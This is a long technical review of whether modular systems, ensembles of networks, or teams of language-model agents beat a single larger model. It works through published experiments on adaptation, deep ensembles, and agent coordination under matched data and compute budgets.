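Needing less data overall and recovering quickly after a change are different properties, but the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis links them. It holds that most real changes affect only a few of a system's mechanisms. If so, a modular system could retrain only the affected parts.

*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables. Every model was a set of small networks, one per variable. Each network used only its variable's direct causes in the modular models, and all the other variables in the monolithic ones. The modular models adapted better when data were scarce, especially when each variable had few causes. This is good evidence for the hypothesis in a favourable setting, where the experimenters already knew what the variables were.

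However, the correct decomposition does not always adapt fastest. Suppose one model of the pizza shop stores how often each of 20 kinds of weather occurs, and how likely each of 20 delivery times is in each kind of weather. A reversed model stores how common each delivery time is, and how likely each kind of weather is given that delivery time. If the climate gets wetter, the weather-based model has to update 20 numbers and the reversed one 420. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) proved in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* that the weather-based model has a large head start in cases like this. But if the shop reorganises so that delivery times no longer depend on the weather, the reversed model can adapt faster.

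A modular system also has to identify which part changed. In a robot simulation in *Compositional Shift Algebra* (2026), a program for doing this was only 71% accurate about the robot's dynamics, and the paper reports the method as a negative result. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) added local experts to simulated walking robots after a change. The experts helped more when the robot's torso got heavier than under much stronger gravity, where the gain was only marginally significant.

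The fairest direct comparison may be a toy simulation. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an agent that had to keep four internal supplies, such as food and water, near their targets. One version was a single network trained on a combined reward. The other had a separate network for each need and added up the networks' preferences. Both versions had 1.09 million parameters. Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed one supply at a level that neither version had seen. Averaged over 50 runs, the modular agent kept the other three supplies steady, while the single network showed no clear recovery. However, the modular agent had richer feedback, because each of its networks received a separate reward. The bidding agents' higher scores on new crafting tasks also suggest that small agents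 adapt better, though the bidding agents started ahead.

### Do ten members learn ten times faster?

Samadi and Schuppert's *T*/*m* estimate assumes that every member's observations add fresh information about the same change. If the task is to average out noise, the learning time shrinks in proportion to the variance of the average, so correlated observations limit the gain. With *T* = 200 minutes and ten members, independent observations would cut the time to 20 minutes. With a correlation of 0.3, it would take 74 minutes, and adding more members could never bring it below 60. Three agents that watch different instruments on one patient are not three independent observers, because they all see the same episode.

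Ten patients are more useful than one only if they undergo the same change. If one patient develops lung failure and nine don't, the nine reveal nothing about it. A slow illness also takes as long to unfold with ten observers as with one. The members of a network also have to stay different from one another. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (Kruijssen, 2026) notes that this is hard because optimisation naturally drives models to converge.

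Most importantly, the estimate assumes that the group has *m* streams of data and the large model has one. A hospital could get much the same benefit by training one large model on all ten patients' readings. The small agents' remaining advantage is that they need to communicate less data. Samadi and Schuppert propose that members exchange mainly the map of which parts are connected, which takes far less bandwidth than sending a large model's parameters.

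### How large models adapt

A large model can adapt to a change without relearning everything. The pretrained network TabPFN, for example, kept up with drifting data just by taking recent labelled cases as input. It needed few cases for some changes and many for others.

A large model can also be adapted by fine-tuning only a small share of its parameters. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) adapted language models to languages with little available text by updating only the internal parts that seemed relevant. This was competitive with other methods that update few parameters. Updating parts that seemed irrelevant sometimes worked as well or better, so the updated parameters don't have to correspond to a known part of the problem.

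Language-model agents can also store what they learn outside the model. In *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.4-mini built a library of skills during 200 attempts at electricity tasks, then switched to classification tasks. Right after the switch, every method fell back to about the level of an agent with no library, because the tasks had little in common. The best method then learned the new tasks and lost only 3.3 percentage points on the old ones. There were only three runs, but they show that these agents, like modular systems, adapt faster with saved knowledge only if they can reuse it in the new situation.

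Structure can help large models too. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) added a component to language-model agents that widens the range of hypotheses they consider. The component cut one kind of reasoning failure from 28% to 6%. This result supports Samadi and Schuppert's belief in structure, but the structure surrounded a large model instead of replacing it.

### The oxygen experiment

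Samadi and Schuppert tested their idea on 720 minutes of simulated data about a patient on a ventilator. The models forecast the next minute's blood oxygen from 13 inputs, such as breathing rate and ventilator pressure, and have to keep doing so after the simulated lungs deteriorate around minute 360.

The network has three agents, meant to cover ventilation and two ways oxygen fails to reach the blood. Each makes its own forecast from some of the inputs and may blend it with the others' forecasts. A supervisor combines the three results. After the change, a particle swarm searches for better connections. Each particle represents 45 yes-or-no choices about which of the 13 inputs each agent sees and which agents exchange forecasts.

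Neither the network nor the monolithic baseline could follow the patient's oxygen level with 5 minutes of new data. The network could follow it with 10 minutes, while the baseline still lagged with 150 minutes and caught up with 200.

These results are a weak test of the thesis. The "monolithic" baseline is an ensemble of 1,200 small boosted trees, the agents and the supervisor are also boosted trees, and the experiment included no foundation model. The agents all forecast the same final quantity, rather than separate intermediate ones as in the theory, so the network is close to a stacked ensemble with the supervisor as its combiner. The experiment also doesn't test the *T*/*m* claim, because it used only one such network, following one course of illness.

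How the baseline was refitted matters even more. Samadi and Schuppert describe its training on data from before the change, but not how it used the new readings. If the baseline gave all readings equal weight, ten new ones would make up 2.7% of its data and 200 would make up 36%, which could explain the slow recovery by itself. If it used only the ten new readings, its trees couldn't have split, because its settings required at least eight readings on each side of a split. The network chose its connections by their fit to the new readings alone. Some or all of its advantage may come from discarding old data faster, which a single model can also do.

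The network also used more computation. Its search ran 30 particles for 30 rounds, or about 900 candidate structures, and refitted three agents and a supervisor for each, for a total of about 3,600 boosted models. It selected among them using as few as ten readings, so the chosen structure could easily have fit well by chance. The evidence consists of plotted forecasts, with no table of errors and no repeated runs.

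The timing of the network's recovery makes it especially important to repeat the simulation. Under the simulation's formula, the illness's onset is half complete at minute 360 and between 62% and 70% complete ten minutes later. The network therefore recovered before its data included the fully developed illness, even though boosted trees are poor at predicting beyond the range of their training data. It may have learned from early signs before minute 360, or this simulation may have been easy.

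### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test would give every system the same readings, the same prior medical knowledge and the same amount of computation, including any used for search. It would also allow each system's weighting of old data to be tuned. The test would compare the network with the original baseline, a boosted model trained mainly on recent readings, a model that searches for its own best inputs, and a pretrained model that adapts from context. Running the network with its connections frozen would show how much the search contributes. To test *T*/*m*, the experimenters would vary the number of patients and train the single model on all of them too.

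The test would need many simulated patients, with changes of different kinds and speeds. Researchers would report each system's error before the change as well as its recovery time. Some changes should span several agents' assigned roles, because the theory predicts that the agents will handle those badly.

Real patient records would be a harder test. *Real-Time Machine Learning for ICU Hypoxia Prediction* used the open eICU database of American intensive-care patients. Its inputs included past oxygen readings, which were not among the 13 inputs in Samadi and Schuppert's experiment. The database has a reading every five minutes, so a system that needed ten readings to recover would take 50 minutes.

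## Does an ensemble of networks beat one larger network on the same budget?

To build a deep ensemble, an engineer trains the same neural network several times on the same data, each time from different random parameters, and averages the networks' predicted probabilities. The random starts, often with a different order of examples, are enough to make the networks differ without the different training data that bagging uses. This is because a large network can fit the same examples in many ways, and its starting point affects which one training finds.

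Whether an ensemble beats one larger network on the same budget seems to depend largely on how much data there is. One larger language model usually does better when most of its training text is new, while ensembles have done better when data are scarce and training has to reuse them many times.

### What the random starts add

*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that in the 2017 experiments that introduced deep ensembles, five networks did much better than one, and using more than ten helped little. The gain can be large even when the members are about equally accurate. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten copies of ResNet-34, a common image network, to sort photos into 100 classes. The copies averaged 71.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation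 of 0.4 points, and their ensemble reached 76.9%.

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that ensembles help because many objects can be recognised in more than one way. A car, for example, has wheels, headlights and windows. A network that happens to learn wheels first gets most of the training photos of cars right, so it has little error left from which to learn headlights. It memorises the few photos where the wheels are hidden. A network with different starting weights may learn headlights instead, so averaging the networks' outputs can use both features. For a simple two-layer network and data with this structure, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that an ensemble's error rate is about 50 times lower than a single network's. On artificial data without this structure, their ensembles didn't help.

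Averaging also makes the probabilities less extreme. Suppose three networks trained only on cats and dogs are shown a fox, and give "dog" probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.60. Two of them are very confident, but the average is 0.55, close to even odds. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) credits deep ensembles with better uncertainty estimates than cheaper approximate Bayesian methods on data that differs from the training data. Engineers came to use deep ensembles for this reason where a confident mistake would be serious.

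### Two medium networks against one large one

The best-known result in favour of ensembles comes from Google. Wang and Alon (2021), in *Model Ensembles Are Faster Than You Think*, used EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. An ensemble of two B5 networks matched the accuracy of one B7 with about half the computation per image. Training also took less compute, at 96 days on one of Google's TPU chips compared with 160.

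The advantage held for budgets above about 5 billion arithmetic operations per image, and ResNet and MobileNet networks showed the same pattern. Below that budget, a bigger network was probably still a better use of computation than a second small one. The result is five years old and compares ensembles only with larger versions of the same designs. If a design gains little from extra computation at its largest sizes, two medium networks can beat its largest version without beating the best single network that could be built with the same amount of computation.

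Wang and Alon saved even more computation with cascades, which run the second network only when the first network's confidence is low. If each network needs 10 billion operations per image and the first has high confidence on 70% of images, the average is 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13 billion operations, although a hard image still needs 20 billion. Cascades beat single networks at every size tested, and one matched B7 with 5.4 times less computation.

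### When an ensemble is nearly the same as a wider model

The main theoretical case against ensembles comes from Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They studied random-feature models, which resemble neural networks in which only the last layer learns. The program draws *D* random functions of the input, called features, and never changes them. Training only sets a weight θ for each one:

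h(x) = [θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_D φ_D(x)] / √D

With more features than training examples, the model is overparameterised and many sets of weights fit the examples exactly. Training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent also finds if it starts from zero. Each member of the ensemble has its own random features but the same training examples.

The theorem compares the average of infinitely many such models, each with *D* features, with a single model that has infinitely many features. Dern and colleagues concluded that the two make the same prediction for every input. If so, an infinite ensemble predicts no better than a wide enough single model, on familiar or unfamiliar data.

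On a finite budget, the comparison comes down to variance, because the ensemble and the single model have the same average prediction. If the features behave like independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the variance of a model trained on *N* examples is proportional to 1/(*D* − *N* − 1). Averaging *M* models divides this by *M*, while one model with all the features has *MD* in place of *D*. With 100 examples and ten members, this gives:

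| Features per member | Ensemble's variance, relative to one model with all the features |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 |

The single model always has the lower variance, but the difference almost disappears once each member has many more features than there are examples.

Dern and colleagues claim that the two limits are equal for nearly any kind of random feature, which is too broad. Suppose there is one training example, with a target of 1, and each feature is equally likely to be type A, with a value of 1 on both the training example and a new case, or type B, with a value of 2 on the training example and 0 on the new case. These features meet the conditions they list. An infinitely wide model predicts 0.20 for the new case, but two-feature models predict 0.35 on average and 20-feature models 0.21. The equality is exact for Gaussian features. For other kinds,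 it may be only an approximation that improves as the members get wider, which still supports their practical conclusion about large models. They also found that the difference between the limits stays small if training adds a slight ridge penalty, which discourages large weights.

In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) divided a fixed number of features among *K* models and chose the best ridge penalty for each *K*. They proved, under a Gaussian approximation, that the expected error is lowest for one large model and rises with every further division, even when the models have fewer features than training examples. The error rises because, at the same bias, enlarging a model reduces variance faster than adding members does. In their image tests, dividing the features did little harm as long as each member had at least about as many features as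 there were training examples.

If the ridge penalty is poorly chosen, a large model can overfit and do worse than an ensemble. This may have happened in *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks* (2026). Echo state networks also learn only their output layer, and larger groups of them did better at every computing budget tested. But the individual networks got worse beyond a certain size, which shouldn't happen with a well-chosen penalty.

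### Networks that learn their own features

Ordinary neural networks learn their features, so these proofs don't apply to them directly. But Dern and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small networks on 12,000 records of Californian house prices. Ensembles had about the same error as single larger networks with the same total number of parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li found a difference, however, when they compared ten separately trained networks with the same ten trained jointly, so that a single loss governed their summed output. Both versions have the same number of parameters. The table gives accuracy on photos from 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 classes (CIFAR-100):

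| Type of model | One model | Ten trained separately | Ten trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-feature version of a ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 69.2% | 73.3% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-28-2, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% |

Joint training was best for random features, as the theory predicts, but for real networks it was slightly worse than one network. Once the joint model fits the training photos with one set of clues, little error is left for its other parts to learn from. But ten networks side by side are a rather poor design for a large network, so this result doesn't show that an ensemble would beat a well-designed wide network.

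A single network can also learn from an ensemble. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained one ResNet-34 to reproduce the averaged probabilities of the ten networks, a method called distillation, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 73.7%. The single network therefore had enough capacity for some of the ensemble's gain, but ordinary training had not achieved it.

### Language models with scarce and plentiful text

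Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low a language model's loss could go with only 200 million tokens of text but unlimited computation. They trained models of several sizes, fitted a curve to the losses and extrapolated it. A single model of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.43. An ensemble of unlimited 300-million-parameter models would reach 3.34, or 3.27 if each member trained for longer with a weaker penalty on large parameters. An ensemble of only three members had a loss below 3.43.

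Kim and colleagues tuned the penalty for the single models and found that the best setting was up to 30 times the usual one, so overfitting doesn't explain this result. Distillation also worked here. One 300-million-parameter model trained on the output of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, so the extra computation of running all eight need not be permanent.

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) compares an ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models with one 340-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens, with a training budget of 40 passes over the text. The ensemble's loss was 0.16 lower, so it gave the correct next token a probability about 17% higher on average (a geometric mean). This comparison was less fair to the single model because Yang and colleagues did not penalise large parameters, so overfitting probably accounts for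 part of the gap.

The larger network usually wins when text is plentiful. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared pairs and triples of language models with single models on the same total parameters or the same training computation. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss. An ensemble wins only if

average member's loss − ensemble's loss > average member's loss − larger model's loss

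The left side is the gain from averaging and the right side is the gain from building a bigger model. Both get smaller as models grow, but the gain from size shrinks faster. In Pythia, a family of open models, making the members ten times larger cuts the gain from averaging by about 27%. It cuts the part of the loss that a better model could still remove by about 36%, and the gain from size shrinks by roughly the same proportion.

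If these trends continue, an ensemble with any fixed number of members will eventually outperform a single model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues saw some ensembles overtake single models on specialised data such as music notation and chess games. For ordinary text, the prediction depends on extrapolating the curves and on an uncertain estimate of the lowest possible loss.

### Do ensembles cope better with unfamiliar inputs?

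An ensemble usually loses less accuracy on changed data than its own members do, but a fairer comparison is with a single network that starts out equally accurate. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues made this comparison in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), using 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. They tested each network on photos like those it was trained on and on photos of the same classes from another source.

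Among single networks, accuracy on the familiar photos predicted accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly. The same relationship held for ensembles of four. Suppose that single networks scoring 90% on the familiar photos score 70% on the new ones, and those scoring 95% score 80%. An ensemble that raises accuracy on the familiar photos from 90% to 95% would then score about 80% on the new ones, as would a larger single network that reached 95%. Mixing different designs in one ensemble didn't change this.

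An ensemble and a single network can be equally accurate on different budgets, though. In one of Abe and colleagues' comparisons, four ResNet-18 networks performed almost identically to one wider network on both familiar and new photos. Dern and colleagues describe the single network as four times as wide. If that applies to every layer, it has about 16 times the parameters of one ResNet-18, so the ensemble matched it with about a quarter of its parameters.

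Some evidence also suggests that ensembles cope better with unfamiliar data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which a large network and an ensemble with the same number of parameters did about equally well on familiar data. It also describes a 2025 follow-up in which the large network did worse on unfamiliar data at equal computation. Together, these results conflict with the single line that Abe and colleagues found, and the size or kind of change in the data may explain the difference.

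Engineers also use disagreement among the members as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Abe and colleagues checked this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement

They measured uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If one network gives cat and dog probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, each has an uncertainty of 0.18. Their average, 0.5 and 0.5, has an uncertainty of 0.5, and the extra 0.32 comes from disagreement. If both networks had given 0.5 and 0.5, the average would have the same uncertainty, but none of it would come from disagreement.

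Ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar photos. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar photos on which individual members were equally unsure, the disagreement was nearly the same. Disagreement therefore added little to the warning that a single network's uncertainty already gave.

Disagreement between an ensemble's members may instead show where a larger model would answer differently. In the random-feature theory, the members' variance is the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model. Abe and colleagues found that a larger network and an ensemble improved on a small network for mostly the same photos, with a correlation of 0.81. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared language models with a larger reference model. For the bigger language models, disagreement predicted differences from the reference model better than a single model's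 uncertainty did. Disagreement is useful for deciding which cases to send to a more capable model, but it misses cases where all the members make the same mistake.

Ensemble members with the same design and training data are likely to share many weaknesses, and averaging protects only against those that some members lack. An attacker can exploit the shared weaknesses by changing an input until it gets through. If the input fools every member in the same way, the members don't disagree, so disagreement can't be used to detect the attack.

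### Pairing a large network with a small one

Many engineers now fine-tune a large pretrained model instead of training one from scratch, which makes deep ensembles both more expensive and less effective. Ensemble members that share part of their training end up more alike. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this effect in small language models. Their fitted trend predicts that members sharing the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than members trained entirely separately.

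Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, avoided both problems by pairing a large image classifier with a much smaller one of a different design. Each network gives every class a score before the scores become probabilities, and the duo adds them with two learned weights:

duo's score = *a* × large network's score + *b* × small network's score

For example, the large network might score a photo 2.0 for "van" and 1.8 for "truck", while the small one scores it 0.5 and 1.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.3, the duo's scores are 1.75 for "van" and 1.89 for "truck", so the small network changes the answer. It can do so only because the large network's two scores were close. Fitting the weights on held-out examples takes seconds, and *b*, the small network's weight, can fall to zero if that network is useless.

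One possible pair combines a network that needs 15 billion operations per image and is right 84.1% of the time on ImageNet with one that needs 1.6 billion and is right 79.7% of the time. Adding the small network increases computation by about 11%, while adding a second large one would double it. Across five test sets, pairs were consistently more accurate than the large network alone when the small network added at least 10% to the computation. Smaller partners didn't improve accuracy and occasionally reduced it slightly. Giving both networks equal weight made very uneven pairs clearly worse than the large network alone.

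Even the smallest partners improved the uncertainty estimates. Zhou and colleagues kept the large network's answers and used the duo only to decide how far to trust them. The duo's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the large network's own confidence did. A system that passes doubtful cases to a person could therefore answer more cases itself while staying 98% accurate.

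Zhou and colleagues tested only image classification, and their baseline was the large network alone. An engineer who has already trained a large classifier can add a small partner with little extra computation. Someone starting from scratch could instead use the extra 10–20% for a slightly larger network, and the experiments don't show which would do better.

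## Do teams of language-model agents beat a single agent on the same budget?

Teams of language-model agents beat a single agent on some tasks, mainly when the work divides into separate parts or has become too long for one agent to keep track of. On many other tasks, a single agent with the same budget does as well or better.

If four agents write 2,000 tokens each, a single agent on a matched budget may write 8,000. Another fair opponent is four agents that write 2,000 each and never communicate. When the four are searching for something, this second test is called best-of-N: N independent attempts, counted as a success if any one of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

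1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If one agent succeeds on 30% of attempts, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is 76%, and with ten attempts it is 97%. A team of four that succeeds 70% of the time therefore does much better than one agent trying once, but worse than four agents working separately. For this reason, *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) used independent attempts (best-of-N) as its baseline.

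Best-of-N works only if there is a way to check which attempts succeeded, such as a program that checks proofs. Otherwise a vote or a judge has to choose among the attempts, and may choose badly. The attempts must also differ. A model that solves the same 30% of problems on every attempt will still have solved only 30% after ten attempts.

### Where teams gained and lost

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of design, model and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

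- In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs together.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator agent hands out subtasks and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its members can also message one another.

The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate with two of the designs, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% is listed as +80.8%.

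| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The average change over all tasks and team designs was −0.3%, but some gains and losses were very large. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read a company's filings while another reads the news. Crafting an item, by contrast, takes a few steps that depend on one another. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

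The independent teams' program joined the outputs without comparing them, so the teams' results are not evidence against best-of-N or voting. Best-of-N would have picked out a success, and in a vote, correct answers could have outnumbered a mistaken one.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones, where the orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the answer. These figures are estimates, based on logs of the agents' work, of the extra work that errors caused. The failure rate rose far less, from about 53% for single agents to about 63% for independent teams, or 1.2 times as often.

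The researchers then fitted a formula to predict success from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, and several measures of coordination. It explained 37% of the variation in success across configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A version without the coordination measures explained 36%, so they added very little. The formula was better at ranking designs, picking the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations.

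The best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well, and break even when the single agent's success rate is about 45%. Part of this is arithmetic, because an agent that succeeds 57% of the time has no room to improve by 80%. One exception is the office tasks, where decentralised teams did 5.6% better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models should pass the 45% mark on more tasks.

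Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same allowance of reasoning tokens. However, hybrid teams had nearly the same success rate as single agents but only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used about five times as many tokens in total.

### Can messages replace the full context?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in a single agent's context (the text it can read at once), and M the messages that the agents in a team write from C. A standard result called the data processing inequality then gives

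I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reasoning is simple. An agent that has C could write the messages itself and then do whatever their reader would have done, so the best use of C is at least as good as the best use of M. Suppose one agent reads forty complaints to the pizza shop and tells another agent that most are about late deliveries. The second agent can't discover that all the late orders had to cross the same bridge.

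The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. Real models overlook details, especially in long texts, so a short summary may be more useful to them than the full record. The argument also doesn't apply when a team gathers information that the single agent never had, which may partly explain why teams did well at financial analysis.

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several facts in sequence. They set the same cap for teams and single agents on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. In a relay, agents carry out the steps of a plan and pass their results forward. In a debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In an ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer. The table gives accuracy averaged over four models and two sets of questions:

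| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Relay | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A cap of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, but it barely improved after 1,000. By 10,000, the debaters and the ensemble had almost caught up, but the relay had not.

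With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beat the single agent on the harder questions, scoring 47.0% against 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Asking the single agent to consider ambiguities before answering raised its score to 45.5%. Gemini's single agents often stopped well short of the token cap, while its teams wrote more because they made several calls, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the teams.

To test the assumption about context, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the tokens in the context with random ones. The single agent did better than the relay when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but worse at 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead.

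### When splitting a long task pays

Random tokens are an artificial substitute for the notes and tool outputs that an agent accumulates during a long job. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, October 2026) models that build-up directly. As its context grows, an agent becomes less reliable at each step (the attention tax). Starting a fresh agent from a summary removes the build-up but loses information (the handoff tax).

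They measure both taxes as −ln(probability of success), so that the losses from successive steps add up. Suppose each step adds *k* tokens to the context, each token adds λ to the loss of every later step, and each handoff costs *h*. If every agent does *m* steps, the attention tax averages about λ*km*/2 per step and the handoff tax *h*/*m*. On a long task, their sum is lowest when

m = √(2h/(λk))

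For example, if an agent checks accounts and each transaction adds 400 tokens, then λ = 0.000005 and *h* = 0.02 give √(0.04/0.002) ≈ 4.5 transactions per agent. If a longer context did no harm, λ would be zero and one agent should do the entire job, as Tran and Kiela also concluded.

Anchan and Sen tested their model with gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, on ledgers with a running balance. Some transactions cancelled earlier ones and identified them only by number, so the agent needed to remember the amounts. One system used a single agent throughout, and the other started a fresh agent from a short note every five transactions. The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong while its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% wrong once it exceeded 36,000.

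They measured the two taxes separately and used them to predict how many ledgers each system would get through without a mistake, leaving out percentage fees, which depend on the earlier balance:

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Fresh agents, predicted | Fresh agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

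The predictions are good, though Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis after the runs finished. In their model, splitting becomes worthwhile at about 10 transactions, but they tested only longer ledgers, so the experiment doesn't confirm that threshold.

Which system uses fewer tokens depends on whether the budget counts tokens read or only tokens generated. With 100 transactions, both generated about 10,000 tokens per ledger, but the single agent read 2 million tokens and the fresh agents read 200,000. The single agent read more because it reread its growing context at every step. With 20 transactions, the fresh agents generated twice as many tokens as the single agent.

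The model doesn't require a second agent, either. A single agent that cleared its context every five transactions and continued from its own notes would incur the same taxes.

How a task is divided also matters. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that used long records of investors' transactions. GPT-5 scored 57.0% by voting over repeated answers and 96.5% with an expert's division of the work, which cost 16% more. Automated team designs gained at most 6.6 points and cost roughly two to five times as much as the vote.

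### Learning what to share

Jha and colleagues trained agents to decide for themselves when to send and read messages, unlike the teams described so far, which people designed. Each team had four copies of one small language model, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters depending on the task, and all four earned the same reward if any of them succeeded. The shared reward therefore trained a single set of parameters, whereas each bidding agent in market-based post-training had its own.

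To test whether the agents could pool information, the researchers gave each one a private number. At least one agent had to submit the complete list in order. Teams with the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, after learning to broadcast each number about once. When agents earned a reward only for their own correct list, teams succeeded 13% of the time. Sending a number then helped only the other agents, so many learned to wait for their teammates' numbers and never send their own.

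The trained agents could work in larger groups, and groups of eight succeeded about 55% of the time. With twelve agents, the shared-reward groups were still 18 points ahead of the alternatives, but with sixteen, every method performed poorly.

This is partly because an agent in a group of sixteen needs fifteen numbers from others. If each number is sent, read and recorded correctly 95% of the time, independently, the agent gets all fifteen with probability 0.95¹⁵ = 0.46. In a group of four, the probability is 0.95³ = 0.86. Any agent may complete the list, which helps, but at a fixed reliability the chance that at least one does still eventually shrinks exponentially as the group grows. To have all the numbers 93% of the time, an agent needs each transfer to be 97.6% reliable in a group of four and 99.5% reliable in a group of sixteen.

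The measured decline was steeper. If each transfer were 97.6% reliable, a group of eight would succeed about 84% of the time, but the measured rate was 55%. Transfers probably became less reliable as the group grew, because each agent had more messages to track and no more tokens to do it with.

Jha and colleagues also sent agents into mazes of 391 rooms, where any agent could find the exit alone. They compared teams with best-of-N for agents trained alone, using the same training budget and the same number of tokens per agent. Teams of four found the exit 89.6% of the time and best-of-four 80.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Teams of six beat best-of-six by a significant 7.3 percentage points. The advantage disappeared with eight or more agents, because independent search was already close to perfect.

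All the agents saw a room's doors in the same order and tended to try the same one first. Messages helped by letting them claim different branches, which cut the overlap in the rooms they explored by nearly half. Individual rewards worked as well as the shared reward in the mazes, since a report about a dead end helps everyone search. However, teams of four did no better than best-of-four unless the agents were first given examples of how to explore a maze. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might give somewhat different results.

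### Voting on every step

A long chain of steps is fragile for the same reason a large group is. An agent that gets 99.99% of its steps right has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰).

Meyerson and colleagues nevertheless achieved this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, which Anchan and Sen discuss. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system handles one move at a time:

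1. Fresh agents receive the current positions of the discs and propose the next move.
2. The system collects proposals until one move is *k* votes ahead of any other.
3. It makes that move and passes the new positions to the next agents.

Suppose each proposal is right with probability *p*, independently, and there is only one plausible wrong move. The wrong move then wins the vote with probability

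1/[1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ]

For *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about one error in 970,000 moves, so a million-move run has roughly a one-in-three chance of having no errors. A lead of four takes about four proposals per move and gives one error in 96 million, which raises that chance to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a task a thousand times longer would need a lead only one or two votes larger.

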